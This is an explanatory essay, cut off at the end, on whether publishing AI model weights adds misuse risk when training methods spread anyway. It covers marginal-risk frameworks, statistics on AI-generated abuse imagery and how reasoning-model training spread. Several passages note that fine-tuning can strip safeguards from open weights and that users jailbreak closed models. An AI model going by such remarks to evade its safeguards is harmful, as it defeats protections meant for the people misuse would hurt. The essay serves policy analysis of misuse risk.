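# Does releasing AI model weights increase misuse when training methods spread anyway?

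## Open weights, closed models and training methods

A large language model is a program that turns one piece of text into another. Its weights, also called parameters, are a very long list of numbers that account for almost everything that distinguishes it from other models. A report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), required by a 2023 executive order, describes weights as numerical values that result from training and determine how a model behaves. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, though they may keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers can only send text and get text back through a website or an API (an interface by which one program calls another).

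People have disagreed for years about whether publishing model weights helps those who want to do harm. One argument is that publication changes little because the techniques behind closed models reach the makers of open-weight models within months anyway. Whether that follows depends on how useful a technique is to someone who lacks the weights, which in turn depends on how models are made.

### How training produces weights

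In outline:

> output = model (weights, prompt)
>
> weights = training (method, data, computing power)

Using a model requires its weights, or access through someone who holds them, and a computer to run it, while training one requires a method, a lot of data and a lot of computing power. For a rough sense of scale, the download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the latest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, as is common.

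Developers train a model's weights in stages. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for the model of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The training program gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "Water freezes at zero", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the next word in the original sentence is "degrees", the program shifts each weight slightly to make "degrees" more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The larger version of Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, trained this way on about 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter stretch on material chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another on long documents. The result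 is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well write five more questions, as though the page were an exam paper.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In one form, fine-tuning on examples, developers collect requests paired with good answers, such as "Explain a mortgage to a twelve-year-old" with a clear explanation, and adjust the weights until the model produces similar answers. Developers train many refusals the same way, using examples that pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal. Refusals learned this way are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training.

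In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies problems whose solutions a program can check, such as an equation with a known root, instead of example answers to imitate. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely. This also works for software, where a set of tests checks whether the code runs properly. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added a step between training on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

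The whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for pretraining and its follow-ups and nine for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That covers applying a finished recipe once to a fairly small model, but not the research that produced the recipe.

Post-training now matters more than its nine days out of 56 would suggest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One example is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai (the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu). Its developers write in the model card *GLM-5.3* that it uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". On ExploitBench, a test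 of turning software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On a related test of 869 tasks, with a two-hour limit, successes rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai made these measurements itself, and the developers add that the skill grew faster than they had expected. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* similarly describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work.

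### Four things that can spread

An AI capability can spread through at least four things: the model's weights, its training method, its training data and its outputs. Developers can release any of these on purpose or by accident, and some are much more useful than others to whoever obtains them.

Someone with the weights has a working model and can run it on their own or rented machines, fine-tune it on new examples, compress it or merge it with another. NTIA points out that all of this takes far less skill and computing than training from scratch, and that hostile users can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on. The developer cannot see what users do with the model or take it back. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator, so removing a web page would not have slowed the copying. Weights can also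 leak online, as Meta's LLaMA model did in March 2023, according to press reports cited by NTIA.

People who download a model's weights still need hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, needed at least eight H100 chips even when compressed, which would cost about $200,000 before servers. Smaller models run on a personal computer, and people who lack the hardware can rent it.

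A training method is the knowledge of how to design the network, what data to use in what order, and how to set up reinforcement learning so that a long run stays stable. It spreads through technical reports, code and people who change jobs. A competent team can use it to train a new model or improve one it already has, provided that it also has the chips and the data. Developers of open-weight models often publish much of their method together with the weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training software on the same day as the Kimi K3 weights. Even a short announcement can help a rival decide what to invest in next, for example by revealing that large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields worked well.

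With access to a model's training data, a researcher can trace an answer back to documents that may have shaped it. A developer can train another model on the same data, or remove some of it first. Removing data bears on misuse because it affects what the weights can later do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before publishing the model. General pretraining text runs to trillions of tokens and is of little use to anyone without a data centre, but a person who has already downloaded a model could fine-tune it on a small set of worked examples for one skill.

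Outputs are the one thing users get from every model in public use, open or closed. A customer can use code or a chemical explanation from a closed model directly, and he can also collect many answers and train his own model on them, which is called distillation. But he has to request each new output from the provider. Solaiman and colleagues note that an API operator can identify users, limit how much they request and block them at any moment, whereas someone who runs a model on their own hardware can do so unobserved.

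### From closed service to fully open release

Model releases range from open to closed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are at the closed end, where the public gets a model's outputs but not its weights. Amazon (2026) lists both under closed weights in the comparison table for its own new model.

By contrast, Amazon's Ergo is an open-weight model. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters. Customers can use it through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, or download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). So an open-weight model can also be a service, and many of its users never download the weights. Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 through a single marketplace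 on the day its weights came out. A hosting company can monitor and refuse its customers much as OpenAI can, but a customer it refuses can go to another host or run the model on their own machine.

A company can also release the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and resell the model, while keeping its main GPT models closed. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) describes how licence terms vary. Z.ai asks companies with more than $10 billion in revenue for a security review before they use GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI asks firms that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once they pass $20 million. Courts have tested few of these conditions, Lambert adds, and a person planning a crime is unlikely to read them.

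A model can also go from closed to open within weeks. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed further hardening. It released them on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

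Olmo 3 is at the most open end of the range. Its developers released the final weights, the intermediate versions from each stage, the training data, the code and the logs. Lambert reserves "open source" for releases roughly like this, with data and code as well as weights, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their data, partway to that standard. News reports often call any downloadable model open source. The distinction matters less for misuse than for science, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model. In that respect Kimi K3.1 Pro is as open as Olmo 3, and it is much more capable.

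### The question

The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public under a permissive licence since June 2026. If Z.ai had never published the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, anyone who wanted the newer model's skill at attacking software, without supervision, would already have had the right base model. They would still have needed the post-training method, which other developers were likely to learn or rediscover, as well as suitable practice tasks and enough computing power for a long run of reinforcement learning. Alternatively, they could have waited for someone else to do the work and publish the result. Once the GLM-5.3 weights were released on 28 August, they needed only to download them and have a machine big enough to run the model.

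If the training method will spread anyway, the question is how much more harm people would do if the developer also published the weights than if it didn't. Policy writers call this additional harm marginal risk.

Technology companies disagree about the risk of open weights in general. GitHub, the software-sharing platform, told NTIA that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, and that any assessment should take into account what closed models, books and web searches already offer. On 17 August 2026, with the GLM-5.3 weights still unpublished, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts his warning with early tests of other open-weight models, which suggested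 that the threat might be smaller than feared. Neither GitHub's position nor Brockman's depends on how fast training methods spread. Taking that speed into account leads to two possible answers about whether releasing weights increases misuse.

Some people think publishing weights adds little to misuse because capabilities spread with training methods. On this view, once several laboratories know how to train a model to a certain level, one of them will publish weights at that level, so another developer that withholds its weights delays access by a few months at most. In the meantime, a determined attacker can use older downloaded models, closed services and the open internet.

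People who think releasing weights adds a good deal to misuse reply that very few would-be attackers could carry out a training method themselves. If attackers can download the weights, they get a finished model without paying to train it, and there is no provider who might notice them and cut them off. They add that even a few months' delay can help, since defenders can use the time to prepare, and that nobody can recall weights after release.

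## How to measure what a release adds

Measuring marginal risk means comparing the world with the release to a baseline, the world without it. Nobody can observe both worlds, so an analyst has to estimate at least one. Suppose a fraudster uses a downloaded model to write an email that passes for a message from his victim's bank. The email counts towards marginal risk only to the extent that he couldn't have written one as good, or sent as many, with the tools he already had.

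### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They borrowed from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of writing down who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. Spear phishing, which is fraudulent email tailored to its victim, shows how their six steps work:

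1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have. A lone fraudster works differently from a state agency.
2. Describe the existing risk. How much spear phishing goes on without open-weight models, and what does it cost the victims?
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems and laws against fraud.
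4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If the filters stop the new emails as reliably as the old ones, the model has added little.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. They can improve the filters, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

In the fourth step, an analyst can compare a release with the world as it is, or with a more limited release of the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues add that anyone who uses the API comparison has to check how well the API's safeguards work in practice, since users sometimes get around them.

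"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse linked to open-weight models. Six of the seven left the analysis incomplete, and four of those offered no evidence of marginal risk. Hazell showed in 2023 that language models could write personalised phishing emails, but not that the emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. Musser showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which is probably larger than the cost of writing. Gopal and colleagues studied whether models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses, but did not compare the models with what was already on the internet. Seger and colleagues discussed malware without clearly identifying who would use it or comparing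 open-weight models with closed ones. Only Thiel and colleagues, writing about computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that none of the other six studies by itself established an increase in risk. They did not conclude that the studies were wrong, and the gaps in the studies did not show that the risk was small.

They also worked through two cases themselves. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models low. Attackers and defenders had used such tools for decades, and they knew of no case of a malicious user succeeding with an open-weight model. A closed model offered little extra protection, because a request to find a flaw in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. When they gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and Llama 2, an open-weight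 model from Meta, both found the flaw. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable.

These findings are about models from early 2024. The low rating for finding flaws depended on two assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The jump in GLM-5.3's scores for turning flaws into working attacks is a reason to recheck the second assumption.

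NTIA used a narrower definition in its report later in 2024. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA found that risks meeting all three conditions were "difficult to assess based on current evidence". Researchers mostly studied models after their release, so their results described the baseline for the next model but not what that model would add. NTIA warned that unless research and monitoring changed, evidence strong enough to justify restricting models might arrive only after those models were released.

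More than two years later, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026).

### A formula for the extra harm

The six steps tell an analyst what to find out. To see how the answers combine, it helps to write the extra harm as a sum:

> extra harm = sum over types of actor of:
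>
> (attempts per month) × (success rate with the release − success rate without it) × (harm per success) × (months until that actor would have an equivalent anyway)

In symbols, H = Σ aᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) hᵢ tᵢ, where i is a type of actor. The rate q is what those actors achieve with their best alternative, so it is rarely zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that petty criminals attempt a type of fraud 200 times a month, and that a newly released model raises their success rate from 1.2% to 2%. That gives 200 × 0.008 = 1.6 extra incidents a month. If they would have had an equally good model after five months anyway, the release adds 8 incidents. If they would have had to wait 24 months, it adds about 38.

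The spread of training methods mostly affects the last term, the months, and its effect depends on the actor. Reading a technical report on reinforcement learning doesn't make a petty criminal better at fraud. He has to wait until somebody uses the method to train a model and he can get hold of that model, or of a service that runs it and tolerates his use. An expert team with its own chips may need only the method, so publication can be enough to end its wait.

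For that reason, the formula needs separate entries for different actors. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. He proposes describing attackers by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can keep trying. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how much the type of actor can matter. One unit of harm is the harm done by one ordinary fraud.

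| Actor | Attempts per month | Success with release | Success without | Harm per success | Months | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty criminals, equivalent soon | 200 | 2% | 1.2% | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Petty criminals, equivalent late | 200 | 2% | 1.2% | 1 | 24 | 38 |
| Professional gang | 20 | 31% | 30% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Group planning a mass killing | 0.05 | 1% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 5 | 12.5 |

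The gang succeeds far more often than the other groups, but the release adds little because the gang would have done nearly as well without it and would soon have had an equivalent. The last group makes three attempts in five years and nearly always fails, but it still contributes more than the petty criminals do over the same five months because one success would be so destructive. For the gravest harms, the most important term is therefore the least certain, since nobody can distinguish a 0.5% success rate from a 1% success rate with only three attempts in five years.

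The formula holds attempts constant, but an easy tool may attract people who would never have tried. If the release also raised the petty criminals' attempts from 200 to 300, they would succeed 6 times a month with the release and 2.4 times without it, and the extra harm over five months would be 18 incidents instead of 8. The formula also treats every month alike, although the first months after a release may be worse than later ones if defenders need time to adjust. Finally, it counts only harm. Kapoor and colleagues say that their own procedure also does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

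### What belongs in the baseline

The success rate without the release depends on what else a person could use, including search engines, textbooks and experts. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia adds little, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. But a novice may need weeks to find and understand a public fact, so checking whether an answer appears online isn't enough. It is better to compare people who attempt a task with the model to similar people who attempt it with a search engine.

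Closed models belong in the baseline too, because their safeguards sometimes fail. A user may trick a closed model into answering (jailbreaking) or weaken its refusals through the provider's own fine-tuning service. The baseline should reflect how often this works for a given actor over a whole project. It should also count the risk of discovery, since each failed attempt gives the provider a chance to notice the user.

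Older open-weight models stay in the baseline permanently, since nobody can recall them. An analyst should consider both how they perform when downloaded and what a capable person could make of them with further work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss, before its release, with closed models and with three open-weight ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much an outsider could improve an open-weight model by adding web browsing or more training. Without that test, they would have compared a heavily trained version of gpt-oss with other models in their original state, and so overstated what the release added. They gave these comparisons more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases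 because the company could not meaningfully intervene after publishing the weights.

The baseline also has to include equivalent models that other people will train. Analysts can test any that may already exist, but they have to forecast the rest from how far open-weight models usually trail closed ones and which companies are likely to keep publishing. A state agency might also train its own. The spread of methods affects this part of the baseline most, and careful analysts are most likely to disagree about it. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. If one developer measures against a search engine and another against the best model available for download last month, their results can't be compared, even if both call them marginal risk.

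### One release and the practice of releasing

Suppose five companies finish equally capable models in the same month and all publish them, and nobody else would have published such a model for another 24 months. Each company can truthfully argue that its own release added nothing, because petty criminals could have downloaded any of the other four models. The five separate assessments therefore add up to zero incidents, even though the five releases together add about 38 under the invented numbers used earlier.

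Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A company that controls one model and expects the other four to appear anyway is right to estimate the direct effect of its own release as near zero. A government that could stop all five should use 38. If three of the companies are abroad and the government can stop only the other two, its estimate should also be near zero, unless its decision changes what the foreign companies do.

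The argument that releasing weights matters little because methods spread assumes that at least one of the laboratories that learn a method will publish its weights. One may well do so, since several companies now regularly publish strong models. But an argument that relies on the general practice of releasing weights to show that a single release is harmless can't also show that the general practice is harmless. NTIA made a related point in 2024, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model.

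A company can decide only about its own model, but its decision may also influence rivals, who watch what it does. If it holds back, rivals may find it easier to do the same, or they may simply take its customers. Putting this effect at exactly zero means assuming that no rival reacts.

### A baseline that moves

Small increases can add up even when releases come one at a time. Suppose that each new open-weight model raises the petty criminals' success rate by 0.2 percentage points. With 200 attempts a month, each release adds 0.4 incidents a month. If each developer compares its model with the previous one and accepts anything below one extra incident a month, every release passes. After ten releases, the success rate has risen from 1.2% to 3.2%, which means four extra incidents a month. Bengio and colleagues make the general point in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small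 increases can compound into a substantial total risk even if each one looks acceptable.

NTIA's last condition builds this effect into the definition by counting only what future models add to those already released. That makes sense for a regulator deciding about the next model, because a restriction cannot undo past releases. But judging whether the overall policy is working requires a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2024. The drawback is that closed models, cheaper computing and more experienced criminals also contribute to the change since that date, so the analyst has to separate their effects from those of open weights. It seems best to report both comparisons.

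The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends basing the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models, with the most intensive tests and outside audits for a release that surpasses them. But as closed models improve, an open-weight model of a given strength falls further behind them and so qualifies for lighter testing, even though attackers can do as much with it as before. The framework also cautions that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons better than its predecessors. If users can still jailbreak such a model, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical.

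The release under study can also change the baseline. If other companies learn from the model and the documents published with it, an equivalent may appear sooner than it otherwise would.

The more a release helps competitors, the more redundant it looks afterwards. In the petty criminals example, assume that no rival would have had an equivalent for 24 months without the release, but that a rival learns enough from the release to publish one after five. The release then adds about 38 incidents, because the criminals have better tools for the full 24 months and the rival's model would not exist without it. An analyst who looks back and sees the rival's model arriving in month five will count only the first five months and conclude that the release added 8.

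Withholding the weights doesn't stop this process entirely. Competitors can still learn from a closed model what is possible, and its paying customers can collect its outputs for distillation. So the analyst should attribute to the release only the speedup that comes from publishing the weights and accompanying documents. No one can isolate that speedup precisely, so a range of dates for the arrival of an equivalent model reflects the uncertainty better than a single date.

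### Abusive images

People made sexual images of others without their consent long before AI image models existed. Some altered photographs in Photoshop, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had used simpler software to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight image models let people with no editing skills make such images of a particular person on an ordinary laptop, or even a phone. Stability AI put filters on Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight image model from August 2022, but users easily removed them, whereas a closed service can at least enforce such filters.

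On this evidence, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk considerable and saw no easy defence. They thought it was no longer feasible to stop the general-purpose models from spreading, and saw more promise in acting against models tailored to produce such images and against the websites that distribute the results. One study they graded, by Lakatos, linked the growth of commercial "undressing" services to open-weight models, but did not compare those models with closed ones or with Photoshop. Such services extend the effect of a release to people who have never downloaded a model.

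The evidence on child sexual abuse material is more recent and more detailed. In 2023, Thiel and colleagues found that less than 1% of such material on the forums they studied was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that versions of Stable Diffusion had produced most of the computer-generated material. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material online and works to remove it, identified 4,512 AI-generated still images in 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026, about 2.8 times as many per month.

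AI-generated video appeared even more suddenly. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 videos for 2025, up from 13 for 2024. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and IWF's analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. IWF says only that the new models may have contributed, because its counts also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

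In the same data, some of the videos appear to have replaced still images. Of the 15,036 AI-generated images and videos that IWF assessed over the two years, 8,029 date from 2025 and about 7,000 from 2024. The combined total therefore rose by only about 15%, while the number of videos multiplied. IWF's analysts also had the impression that producers were moving from stills to video. The move made the material worse, since 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into the most severe legal category, against 33% of the AI-generated images. In the formula, much of the change in 2025 was in the harm per success, which a count of files does not measure.

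AI-generated material is still a small part of all child sexual abuse material. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that 3,443 of 63,682 criminal videos, or about 5%, were AI-generated. Such counts can't show how many of the AI-generated files people would have made without open-weight models. Knowing which tools offenders choose, and what they would use if those tools weren't available, helps to estimate that.

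*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) identifies modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) likewise calls open-source systems the offenders' "tool of choice". IWF analysts saw members of offender forums on the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines don't reach) warn one another against cloud services, where the company might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban users who try such services. A closed model with weak safeguards is therefore a poor substitute for these offenders, because using it could expose them even if it produces the image. Without open weights, they would succeed less often than a test of the closed model's filters would suggest.

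Misuse extends beyond members of secretive forums. IWF also found that advertisements on mainstream social media had led members of the public to companion chatbot sites that generated criminal images alongside explicit conversations. It criticises companies for launching image tools without adequate safeguards. Children face harm from classmates as well as from strangers. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, British children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, up from 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software, and a teenager who uses a website may not know or care which model it runs, so an online service with poor safeguards can do as much harm in this group as a downloadable model.

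The evidence from the forums is hard to explain away, though. Offenders who can choose between open and closed models prefer the open ones because having the weights lets them run a model without a company watching. IWF's figures probably understate the amount of material that results, because much of it sits on private devices or passes through encrypted channels that IWF's analysts can't see.

Image and video models illustrate the difficulties with baselines. One more image model, no better than those offenders have already downloaded, would probably add very little in 2026. An assessment that found this would be correct, but it would not measure the combined effect of four years of releases. The first capable open-weight video models were different, because offenders had nothing comparable they could run in private.

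Training methods did play a part. IWF notes that open models trail commercial cloud services by several months, and it expects offenders to benefit from advances that appear first in closed systems. But the offenders it describes modified models that companies had released, rather than training an image model from scratch using published papers. If those companies had published only their methods, most offenders would have had to wait until someone else trained a model and released it.

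## How training methods pass from closed laboratories to open ones

People who can't train a model depend on others to publish one, and they get it sooner if the developers who publish weights quickly learn what closed laboratories know. The best-documented example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first such model, on 12 September 2024 but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on competition mathematics, and published its weights and a description of its method.

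### The routes

Published papers give other developers the most detail, and much of the method behind R1 was published before o1 came out. In 2017 OpenAI published PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simpler version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), seven months before o1. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1.

A closed product also reveals clues to how it was made. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Customers could not read this reasoning, but *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) explains that they could see how many tokens it contained, so they could tell which questions led the model to write the most.

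*O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes an academic attempt, made within weeks, to work out the rest. The researchers searched a tree of possible solution steps and picked paths that took some wrong turns before reaching the right answer. A language model wrote the passages in which the solver notices each mistake, and the researchers fine-tuned another model on the result. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reports that by November they had switched to a shortcut, training on the outputs of OpenAI's own model. DeepSeek's first reasoning model needed neither the tree search nor the ready-made corrections. Several training methods can produce the same visible behaviour, so studying a product narrows down how it was made but doesn't identify the exact method.

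Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives moves from OpenAI to Mistral as an example but doesn't identify any technique that travelled this way. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, lists new addresses for some of its authors. These include three universities, a high school in Shanghai and the trading firm Citadel Securities, but no rival AI company.

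Outsiders can get clues to a laboratory's research from its hiring and publications. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown, known for programs that plan ahead in poker, and had published a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution. Both suggested that OpenAI was working on reasoning. They add that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time per answer.

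Training methods also spread through informal talk, which leaves fewer traces. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, says people in Silicon Valley trade the latest technical secrets after work with friends at other companies. He says Chinese laboratories share ideas more deliberately and build on one another's models. Epoch AI's essay repeats a claim its writer heard "through word of mouth", that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is hearsay, though the writer finds it plausible. Some talk is public. In October 2024, at OpenAI's online event *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three of the company's researchers described how o1 had learned to split problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors.

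Finally, just knowing that something is possible can help. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Once one laboratory has succeeded, others are willing to spend money on a problem they might otherwise have avoided. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which did nearly the same job. DeepMind published the full design of AlphaFold 2 only on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold came out.

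The academics knew that DeepMind had succeeded and what general type of network it had used, but not the exact architecture or training techniques. Their program was also less accurate. Epoch AI puts its score at about 80% on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. It may have used about half as much computing power.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

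DeepSeek's published method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and the algorithm is short enough to explain in full.

GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The checking program scores each answer, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it was than the rest of the group.
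4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage less so.

The advantage of answer i is:

> Aᵢ = (scoreᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, the right ones get √((1 − p)/p) and the wrong ones get −√(p/(1 − p)).

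| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | no signal |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | no signal | none to penalise |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare mistake on an easy one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a common variant that discards such groups.

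This limits what the method can do for someone who has only a weak model. A model that never solves a type of problem gives the algorithm no successes to reinforce. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) similarly suggests that DeepSeek's base model could already produce plausible solutions because it had seen so much mathematics and code in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

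The fourth step needs a brake, because a few lucky answers could otherwise change the model too much. Let ρ be a token's probability under the adjusted weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, the algorithm tries to increase:

> min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.80, 1.28) × A)

Here "clip" means that any ρ below 0.80 counts as 0.80, and any ρ above 1.28 counts as 1.28. Once a token in a good answer has become 28% more probable, raising its probability further brings no gain in that round. The two limits come from *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). DeepSeek also used a small penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

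PPO has the same kind of brake, but it also needs a second network, usually about as big as the model itself, to estimate how well a half-written answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing power, so smaller teams can run it.

### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by training V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, using only GRPO. For each update, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates.

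On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each question and took the most common one, the score reached 86.7%. The answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. No one had shown the model examples of checking and backtracking, but answers that included these steps were apparently right more often, so the algorithm reinforced them.

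R1-Zero was awkward to use because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then had this model write several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks and fine-tuned again. A second round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

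R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. o1 was still ahead on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and on one code-editing test (61.7% to 53.3%). Cloutier and colleagues, using their own mix of benchmarks, found that the first R1 was about 12 points behind o1 and that DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated version in May 2025. So DeepSeek took four months to catch up on some skills and more than eight on a broader measure.

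DeepSeek had the algorithm it used to train R1 before OpenAI announced o1, and its own researchers worked out the rewards and the training stages. The announcement did confirm that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth the expense. It is hard to say how much sooner R1 appeared as a result, and some laboratory would probably have tried the idea anyway, since many were already studying it.

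### The open reproductions

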